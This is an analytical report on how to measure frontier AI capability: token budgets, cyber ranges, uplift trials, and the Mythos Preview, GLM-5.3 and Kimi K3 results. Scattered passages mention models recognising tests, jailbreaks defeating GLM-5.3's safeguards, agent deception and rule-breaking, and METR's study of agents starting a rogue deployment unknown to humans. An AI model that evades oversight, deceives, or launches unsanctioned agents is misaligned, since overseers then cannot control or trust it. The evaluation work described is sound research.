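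Many runs counted as failures ended because the tester stopped them. Statisticians call such results censored, because the tester knows only that success would have taken longer than the limit, if it came at all. At least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successful runs took 42.6 hours or more. If AISI had stopped every run at 40 hours, it would have recorded at most five successes for the same model on the same network. A monitoring body assessing GPT-5.6 Sol's failures should therefore ask how many of its runs reached a limit while the model was still making progress.

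### More ability from the same model

The simplest way to make a test show more of what a model can do is to allow more tokens. In the budget tests that AISI ran with Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only with a larger token budget, and newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. If a laboratory keeps the same token limit from year to year, its tests will therefore probably understate the capability of each new generation of models by more than the last.

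Zero Energy shows how large this effect can be. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* noted that AISI's estimates of how quickly hacking ability was growing used a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. That limit may have been reasonable for shorter tasks, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used about 29 times as many tokens. Even its $50 run probably used around 20 million, if cost rose in proportion. Under the older limit, the 12 successful runs would almost certainly have failed.

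Testers don't always give old and new models the same chance, either. On The Last Ones, AISI ran Claude Opus 4.5 and two other older models 15 times each with up to 10 million tokens, but only five times with up to 100 million. A model that fails five times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 45%.

A later checkpoint can also perform better than the one tested, even though the product's name stays the same. For example, the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower, a range the earlier one had failed to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The GPT-6.2 Astra that AISI tested was a pre-release version, so its results may not match those of the version on sale.

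Other gains need no change to the model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these "non-model gains" and trace them to computing power during use, the software built around a model, and restricted assets.

Inference gain is the improvement from letting a model compute for longer or make more attempts at a task. Goemans and colleagues give the example of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. It performed about as well as o3-mini, a larger OpenAI reasoning model, when it used a technique that repeatedly combines its own draft answers. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

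Systems gain comes from tools, instructions, extra training for a narrow purpose, or software that coordinates several copies of a model. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a debugger and a way to browse code, and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack system around Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Building such a system costs far less than training a model, and once someone publishes the method, anyone can copy it.

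Asset gain comes from resources that the developer and testers don't have, such as a government's store of undisclosed software flaws or classified data on pathogens. It is the hardest to estimate because few outsiders can test a model with such resources. The gain could be very large. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. AISI's results on Zero Energy are therefore a poor guide to what an intelligence agency could do with the same model and its own secret methods.

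Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which might benefit if more responsibility moved from developers to the companies that build on their models. The paper recommends this shift where those companies make a model much more capable, but also recommends that developers keep testing their own models. It gives weight to the objection that the underlying model still matters most, since many of the most impressive systems, including Big Sleep, ran on models at or near the frontier. It argues in response that cheap improvements let more people reach a dangerous level of ability, even if only the best models achieve record results.

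Zero Energy gives the objection some support, since two new models solved a range the older one could not. But GPT-5.6 Sol might have done better with a larger budget and better tools. AISI could find out by giving it several times as many tokens and the tools the Astra models built during their runs. If GPT-5.6 Sol then succeeded, at least part of the gap would have come from the budget or tools rather than the model. If it still made no progress, there would be a better case than there is now that the newer models are themselves much stronger.

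### When a result goes out of date

Once a model has passed a test, the result stays valid. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, will still be able to break into Zero Energy next year if neither the checkpoint nor the range changes. But a failure becomes weaker evidence as people learn to get more out of the model, so a finding that a model can't do something needs to state the conditions under which it lapses, as Brundage and colleagues proposed for audits.

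Goemans and colleagues suggest a way to set those conditions. Since nobody can find the most a model can do, they propose that developers ask what a person or group with given resources could get from it in a given time. Suppose an attacker has $1,000 to spend on computing. At roughly $2.30 per million tokens, the price implied by GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, that buys about 435 million tokens. A tester who uses that many without success has some basis for ruling this attacker out. If the price then halves, the attacker can afford 870 million tokens, twice as many as the tester used.

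Goemans and colleagues propose testing released models again whenever someone finds a new way to improve them. A fixed expiry date would be simple to administer but often wrong, because a useful new scaffold could appear the day after a test or not for a year. Developers could look for these improvements on benchmark leaderboards, code repositories and social media, and share intelligence about attackers. They could also forecast some gains. Forecasting is most promising for inference gains, because performance tends to rise fairly predictably with computing power, and least promising for restricted assets, whose present effect is already hard to measure.

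A regulator that relies on a legal test based on training compute won't see the gain when someone builds a better tool for a model, because the number of operations used to train the model doesn't change.

Missing a dangerous ability matters more in an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall files that people have already downloaded. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers if a later test finds a problem. People can also remove the safeguards from their copies of an open model and keep improving it, so a reassuring test result has to hold for much longer. AISI said its tests might slightly underestimate open models because it had not tuned the set-up for them, according to The Decoder. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, expects open models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. He also advised organisations to treat any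 risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, Help Net Security reported.

Testing would become even harder if models kept learning after release, because each copy might gradually drift away from the model the evaluator tested. Goemans and colleagues consider this a future problem because current models stay mostly fixed after release, since they tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones.

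### What evaluators ask of developers

Interpreting a failure requires some evidence that only the developer has, such as how it trained the model and how well its own staff have got it to perform. METR therefore asks for written assurances. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR gave the company an assurance checklist of statements about the model to confirm. METR wanted to know, among other things, whether changes in the model's design or training had made its written reasoning a less faithful record of how it worked, and whether OpenAI knew of abilities that METR's tests might have missed.

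Each answer can rule out a seemingly harmless explanation for a low score. If the model's written reasoning reflects its actual reasoning reasonably well, an evaluator can read it to see whether the model was stuck or had stopped trying. If the developer's engineers got no further with their best tools, the evaluator probably did enough to draw out the model's abilities. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. AISI found that an agent running in its closed test environment could identify the institute by name.

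An assurance is still only the company's word. Its staff may be mistaken about their own model, as some Anthropic employees were about Mythos Preview's research contributions, and METR could not check every answer itself. But a written statement about a named checkpoint is more useful than a general promise of thorough testing, because outsiders can show that the statement was wrong if evidence of a stronger internal result comes out later.

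A monitoring body could ask OpenAI for GPT-5.6 Sol's best result on a comparable network, and for the tools, budget and number of attempts used to get it. If OpenAI's engineers had already got the model through such a network with ten times as many tokens as AISI allowed, its failures in AISI's tests would mostly reflect a small budget. If a skilled team had spent a month trying and made no progress, those failures would be fairly good evidence of a real limit. If OpenAI declined to answer, the body could report that GPT-5.6 Sol had not solved the range under AISI's conditions, but not that the model was unable to solve it.

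## Does a higher test score mean more power in the world?

A test score measures what a model did on a set of tasks, but governments usually want to know what people could do with the model outside the test. A model can do well on exercises that leave out the hardest part of a real attack, and people may get little help even from a model that outscores experts. Claude Mythos Preview is a good case study because Anthropic made a bold claim about it, dozens of organisations used it on their own software, and outsiders argued publicly about the results.

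*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., April 2026) claimed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had a model as capable. Some people suspected exaggeration, including Marcus, who had not used the model but bet in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that it was "probably not as bad as they say".

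Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) split Anthropic's claim into two parts, finding flaws and exploiting them. Finding a flaw means noticing, for example, that a program can be made to write data outside the memory set aside for it. Exploiting that flaw means crafting an input that uses it to run the attacker's own commands. An attacker needs both skills, while a defender mainly needs to find flaws, although a working exploit also proves that a suspected flaw is real.

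### Seven months ahead of trend

The evidence on exploitation is fairly strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure exploitation, into a capability index. Mythos Preview scored about as high as the trend since early 2025 predicted for a model released seven months later. The 90% interval is 3 to 13 months, so the model was very probably ahead of the trend, but by an uncertain amount. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

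Much of the lead came from ExploitGym and ExploitBench, two new tests in which models try to exploit known flaws in real software. Anthropic supported the development of both, and some of the other scores in the index are its own. AISI's cyber ranges also contributed to the lead, so it doesn't rest only on tests that Anthropic was involved in.

Anthropic's Firefox test had a similar result. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did it 181 times. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws, but it still did better than the older models when Anthropic removed both and reran the test. The test also left out the browser's process sandbox, which limits what an attacker can reach after breaking in, so a success was only part of an attack on someone using Firefox.

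Sceptics and believers disagreed partly because they were discussing different checkpoints of Mythos Preview. Some testers had an early version, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one in April. The early version was about as good as GPT-5.5, which had come out without causing a catastrophe. On AISI's range The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 attempts. The early checkpoint also finished 3, and the later one finished 6. Someone could therefore cite correct results to claim either that the two models were equal or that Mythos Preview was better.

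Saturated tests also made Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 look more alike than they were. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 also scored close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare the two models. Epoch AI could see the gap clearly only once ExploitBench and ExploitGym provided harder tasks.

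### More flaws, and more money to find them

Epoch AI found no unsaturated test of how well models find flaws in source code, so it counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 notable organisations had publicly recorded. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. It will probably rise further, because organisations often record flaws some time after finding them.

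The jump coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with a surge in spending. Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. The public counts are not enough to separate the two effects. An organisation could have found 3.6 times as many flaws by searching 3.6 times as hard with tools no better than before, or by searching 1.8 times as hard with a model that found twice as much for the same effort.

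Several of Anthropic's partners thought the model itself made a difference. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The earlier search had presumably removed some of the easier flaws, which makes the second total more impressive. But without knowing how much effort went into each search, we can't attribute the whole increase to the model. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Palo Alto Networks reported that models like Mythos Preview did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, though this claim also covered OpenAI's models. These companies are informed users, but they were Anthropic's partners and received free credits.

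Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects gives a better idea of how many reported flaws are real. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. By late May, reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 90.6% were genuine flaws and 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. The two samples may have contained different kinds of flaw, but the larger one suggests that the model overstates severity more often than the April figure implied.

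Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details, and found it strange that so few of the flaws had been fixed. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic said that many reports were recent and that volunteers were struggling to keep up. It has a good reason not to publish unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them. It published cryptographic hashes for some of them and promised to reveal the underlying documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw. Outsiders can then check that the flaws were real, but not whether an older model would have found them for the same money.

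### One small flaw in curl

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a very different experience from Mozilla's. Stenberg (2026), who leads the project, reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that a scan with Mythos Preview produced five "confirmed" security flaws. The curl team spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was a real bug with no security consequences, though Epoch AI counts all four as false positives. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model was much better at finding flaws than earlier AI tools, and called the hype "primarily marketing".

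Those tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so many of the easier flaws were gone before Mythos Preview searched the code. Epoch AI took the result as a sign that earlier AI systems were already very good at finding flaws and had probably found what Mythos Preview would otherwise have found.

Later evidence makes that last step doubtful. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that by November the team had confirmed 81 security flaws in curl during 2026. Anthropic's scanning service, which may or may not use a Mythos model, had just reported 45 more, of which the team accepted five, all of low severity. The team had confirmed some of the 81 before the May scan, and others may have been in newer code. Still, curl probably contained more flaws in May than the scan found. Someone outside the project ran that scan and sent the maintainers a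 report, so we don't know how thorough the search was.

curl is also an unusual project. It has been through years of automated testing and several paid audits, and the model's modest result there tells us little about neglected software. An attacker can choose the neglected software.

### Separating the model from the money

To separate the effects of the model and the money, a tester would run an old and a new model on identical copies of the same software, each with a small and a large budget. The models would need the same tools, and reviewers would check the reported flaws without knowing which model had found them. The number of serious, confirmed flaws might look like this (the numbers are invented):

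| | $10,000 budget | $40,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 flaws | 50 flaws |
| New model | 30 flaws | 75 flaws |

An organisation that moved from the old model and small budget to the new model and large budget would find 75 flaws instead of 20, almost four times as many. But with the same budget, large or small, the new model finds only 1.5 times as many flaws as the old one. Field data usually cover only the first and last of these combinations, the old model with the small budget and the new model with the large one. Each model also needs a fresh copy of the software, because a model that is tested second, on repaired code, has fewer flaws left to find.

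Carlini and colleagues came closest to this comparison. They ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the worst crash it caused on a five-step scale. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes on the two lowest steps, a little over twice as many as the older models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which each caused roughly 250 to 275. It also reached the top step, full control of a program, on ten fully patched targets, while neither older model reached that step at all.

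This supports Epoch AI's view that the gain was clearer in exploiting flaws than in finding them. It is also some evidence that the model got better at finding flaws, but one run each doesn't mean equal budgets, because the new model may use more tokens per run or cost more per token. Many crashes are also harmless. On a later Anthropic benchmark that drew on the same collection of projects, Mythos Preview triggered a crash 76.7% of the time and Opus 4.8 61.5% of the time, a smaller gap.

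Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, would be a good place to run the full comparison. The search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and found several dozen problems, including a flaw that had survived for 27 years. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. If Opus 4.6 were run on the same version of the code with the same budget, a monitoring body could see how much the new model added. Later field counts will be even harder to interpret, because Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

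### Networks that nobody defends

AISI's tests come closer to a real attack because a model has to link many steps. In April, Mythos Preview got further through The Last Ones than any earlier model. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

AISI's test ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview also started with access to the network. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say for sure that it would succeed against well-defended ones.

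Alarms could make a very large difference. Suppose that defenders have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each of the 32 steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through all of them unnoticed is

0.95^32 ≈ 0.19.

A model that finishes 60% of its attempts on an undefended network would then succeed only about 12% of the time. If the chance of detection at each step were 10%, it would succeed about 2% of the time. In practice, the chance of detection would vary between steps, and a model with a reason to avoid alarms might set off fewer of them. But even a 2% success rate could be worthwhile to a criminal who can attack thousands of companies cheaply.

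The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower, the industrial range, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first. We can therefore learn little from that failure about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI has since added automated defences in Zero Energy, but there is still nobody watching the network.

### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, a model can't do much harm until a person acts on its advice. An uplift trial measures how much that advice helps by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI and comparing what they achieve. METR similarly assigned its programmers' tasks at random to be done with or without AI.

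By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outscoring 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models this good could make a novice competent in a laboratory. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks that together represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

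Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore found no significant effect, but AI could plausibly have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI. Two more successes with AI would have given the AI group the higher success rate.

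The trial had too few successes to measure the effect well. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists before the results came out. Those surveyed also expected much higher rates than the trial found, about 12% without AI and 27% with it. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

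Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. AI probably helped somewhat, but the result counts against a very large effect. Even if AI had multiplied the control group's success rate by 2.62, only about 17% of the novices would have completed the core tasks.

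AI helps novices much more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The two trials used different tasks, so the gap between their results doesn't measure exactly how much of the benefit is lost in laboratory work. But laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text, and novices may not notice when a model is wrong. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

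People also don't always use a model as well as they could. In Zhang's study, the models working alone often beat the novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. An uplift trial can therefore underestimate what more practised users would achieve.

Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a plan for a difficult virology procedure, and graders counted the errors that would make it fail, out of a possible 18. Twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, against 6.6 for ten people using Opus 4.6. But ten people using the older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. The Opus 4.5 group had an extra day, which could explain the difference, as could chance in groups this small. No one produced a complete plan, and Anthropic stressed that even a perfect one would be hard to carry out.

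*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one combination of people, task and model. It also advises researchers to keep the model version fixed during a trial. Hong and colleagues gave participants GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as they came out, which was more realistic but makes it less clear which models the result applies to.

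### What each kind of evidence costs

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | What a model can do under recorded conditions, and whether it does better than another | Whether people can use the ability, and whether real defences would stop it | About $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two biology benchmarks; quick to repeat on a new model |
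| Uplift trials | Whether access to AI changed what a group of people achieved | Effects on other people, on other tasks and with later models | $1.9 million for the laboratory trial, and over a year's work for four people |
| Field data | What happened outside the laboratory, often on a large scale | How much was due to the model rather than money, attention or other tools | Often cheap for outsiders to collect, but companies may keep flaws private for about 90 days |

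METR's cost estimates suggest money isn't the main obstacle to more uplift trials. One of the organisers of the laboratory trial, writing for METR, thought finding skilled staff was harder. Recruitment is also slow. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that a study of weapons-related tasks invited over 7,000 people to get 527 usable teams. Four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, and the results appeared about six months after it ended.

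Field data can be worth waiting for in cybersecurity, where defenders find and repair flaws every day. For biological weapons, the first clear evidence from the field could be an attack, so a monitoring body has to rely on tests and trials.

The same organiser proposes running large trials about twice a year and relying on test scores for models released in between. If a trial shows little uplift from today's models, a new model with similar scores probably offers little too, at least to similar users. A model with much higher scores would need a new trial. This schedule works only if the company can tighten its safeguards or withdraw the model when a trial shows substantial uplift. An open-weight model would need its trial before release.

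## How can a gain be confirmed without the developer's help?

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its model GLM-5.3, the files people need to run it on their own computers. Testers no longer needed Z.ai's help to evaluate the model. Government institutes in the United States and Japan have since published results for it, as have Irregular, Epoch AI and Z.ai's competitor Anthropic. A monitoring body has much less evidence if a model exists only inside a company, and even less if a state is building one in secret.

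### Models that anyone can download

Japan's AI Safety Institute nearly made a serious underestimate of GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code. It used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model submits attack code to a scoring tool, which runs it and awards up to 16 points. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points at first, while its predecessor, GLM-5.2, averaged 2.80.

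The institute's staff read the logs and found that GLM-5.3 never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings so that the test software turned on the model's reasoning mode and fed its earlier reasoning back to it. GLM-5.3 then averaged 8.34 points, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 reached the highest level, control over what the program executes next, in eight tasks, and GLM-5.2 reached it in none. An official who relied on the first run would have reported that Z.ai's new model was worse at hacking than the old one, although it scored about two and a half times as high once the settings were changed.

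The corrected scores are believable partly because others got similar ones. Z.ai reported about 8.70 points for GLM-5.3. CAISI, the US testing centre, reported about 9.8, but it counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute made only one attempt. For GLM-5.2, the Japanese score was 21.0% of the maximum, almost the same as the 21.4% in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI had checked its set-up for GLM-5.2 by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores.

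These scores don't show that GLM-5.3 can break into someone's browser, because V8 ran without the browser's other protections. The flaws were also public, so the model's training data may have included descriptions of attacks on them. This is a realistic concern because in Irregular's separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory despite instructions not to, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. GLM-5.3 also completed three of Irregular's 13 long simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model.

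Testers have fewer options before a model's weights are released. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 in July, days before Moonshot AI was due to release its weights, and the hosting arrangements limited them to some of their tests. They had to estimate the model's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, which gave a wider confidence interval than for other models. Kimi K3 did not run code of its choosing in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. But it completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, in one of 10 attempts, which nobody would have predicted from its ExploitBench score.

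### Measuring the gap in months

AISI measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the closed model that each one matches and counting the months between their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on these tasks as the best models from February, four months earlier. On a second kind of test, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, over 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens each. AISI combines the two kinds of test to estimate a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025.

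DeepSeek V4-Pro fits that range less well. On the short tasks it matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at hacking, so DeepSeek's lag on that test was probably longer than seven months. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has far fewer of them than short tasks.

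AISI expects its untuned set-up to underestimate capability only slightly. The Japanese institute's first run shows that poor settings can lower scores much more, although the open models AISI tested scored too well to have been affected that badly. AISI also gave each model the same number of tokens rather than the same amount of money. At advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

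The choice of tests can change the estimated gap between models by months. DeepSeek's own results implied that V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading US models, but CAISI put the gap at about eight. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, and some of them were not public. On its scale, V4 Pro scored 800, plus or minus 28 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. CAISI considered V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, released eight months earlier, so the best US models had gained roughly 460 points in that time, or almost 60 a month. At that rate, an error of 28 points equals about half a month of progress, much less than the six-month change from using different tests.

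Estimates for GLM-5.3 differ for similar reasons. CAISI put it about four months behind on cyber tasks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of cyber tests and found a longer gap. Both may be right for the tests they used, so a monitoring body that quotes a lag should also name the tests.

### When the evaluator's government is a rival

CAISI published its latest assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, on 17 September 2026 (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far.

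CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 shows how such an evaluation works. Its staff downloaded the weights and ran the model on the centre's own servers, so the result didn't depend on Z.ai's servers or those of another host. They used the settings Z.ai recommends and the compressed version that Z.ai itself appears to offer customers. For mathematics they also used Z.ai's own instructions, without which the scores were 5% to 10% lower. They switched off the outer safeguards on the US models to reduce refusals. Some of the scores, in percent, were:

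| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (public) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| ExploitBench (public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

The tests in the first two rows are close to saturation, so the similar scores there do not show that the Chinese model has caught up. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

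CAISI belongs to a government competing with China, so political pressure could bias its results in either direction. Officials who want to sell American models would like Chinese ones to look weak, while officials who want tighter export controls may prefer them to look threatening. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous, according to NIST.

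The published numbers show little sign of distortion. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models, and that V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable US model on five of seven tests. Its ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 was higher than Z.ai's own, although the extra attempts probably explain the difference. AISI, using its own tasks, also found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6. The evidence is weakest on PortBench, where the gap is wide and Z.ai can't rerun the test. Britain and Japan are also American allies, so their agreement may not reassure a sceptic in Beijing much. CAISI could address that doubt by giving PortBench to an evaluator in a country that both governments trust.

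Commercial rivals also have an interest in the results they report. Anthropic reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. It also found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. The first finding is good advertising for Anthropic, and although the second is not, it supports the company's warning that dangerous hacking ability is spreading. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 and try to reproduce both findings.

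### What four companies showed METR

Outsiders cannot download a model that a company keeps for its own staff. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026, is the broadest attempt so far to examine such models with the developers' agreement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

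METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It tested the shared models and also drew on information from the companies and a separate exercise in which one of its staff probed Anthropic's defences from inside. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have kept it running against serious efforts to stop it. METR could not have reached that conclusion by testing products on sale, because the answer depends on each company's internal monitoring as much as on its models.

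The companies could redact their private information or leave the pilot silently, but METR believes that the redactions it didn't flag removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, so a government can't learn from the report which company is ahead. METR acknowledged that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Participation was voluntary, so a company with a model to hide could have declined to join.

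### Staff, incidents and invoices

If a company refuses to cooperate and the law doesn't force it to, its employees may be the only people who can reveal that a model exists. Their opinions of what it can do are less reliable, so the most useful disclosures contain records. Suppose the engineer who wrote to the EU AI Office about a simulated break-in attaches the full transcript. Specialists could build a similar network and run the same commands. If the commands work, the attack is probably real, but a person may have written them, or the engineer may have chosen the one success from 500 attempts. A complete list of runs, with dates and the name of the checkpoint, would help settle both questions.

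The Office should also ask whether the engineer watched the runs or heard about them from a colleague. Employees who own shares have a reason to keep quiet, and a recently dismissed employee may have a reason to exaggerate. Motives matter less when the disclosure is a file that others can later compare with the company's logs.

Incident reports describe what a model did outside a test. For example, the Chinese state-sponsored attacks with Claude Code established a minimum for what skilled attackers could do with a model already on sale. Incidents provide much less evidence about a model that a company keeps to itself, because few people use it and the company holds the logs. A lack of reported incidents is also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. The Straits Times reported that Reuters had found at least 20 studies of deception, hidden failures or rule-breaking by agents built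 on Chinese models, but no evidence that any agent had escaped its operator's control. However, someone running an open-weight model on a private server might not notice an escape, or might not report it.

Spending and computing records can't show what a model does, but they can show how large a project was. The number of operations in a training run is

C = N × P × U × T,

where *N* is the number of chips, *P* is the number of operations each chip can do per second, *U* is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and *T* is the time in seconds. Suppose a company rents 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations per second, and they run at 40% of that speed for 29 days. The total is about 10^25 operations, the threshold in EU law. At $2 per chip per hour, the bill would be about $14 million. An auditor who finds an invoice of that size, and no product to explain it, has a good reason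 to ask what the chips were doing.

### Computing power as a ceiling

Outsiders may find no invoices for a state or a secret project, but they can still look for the chips, the electricity and the buildings. Satellite images show construction, substations and cooling equipment, and analysts can estimate a site's maximum power use from its cooling equipment.

Suppose a site can draw 100 megawatts, and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts once its share of cooling and other equipment is included. The site can power about 71,000 chips. If each chip can do 10^15 operations per second, together they could do at most 5.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at full speed, and about 2.2 × 10^26 at a more realistic 40%. Analysts can therefore rule out a much larger training run at this site in that time, but they can't confirm that any run took place, because the developer could have used the chips to answer customers'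 questions instead.

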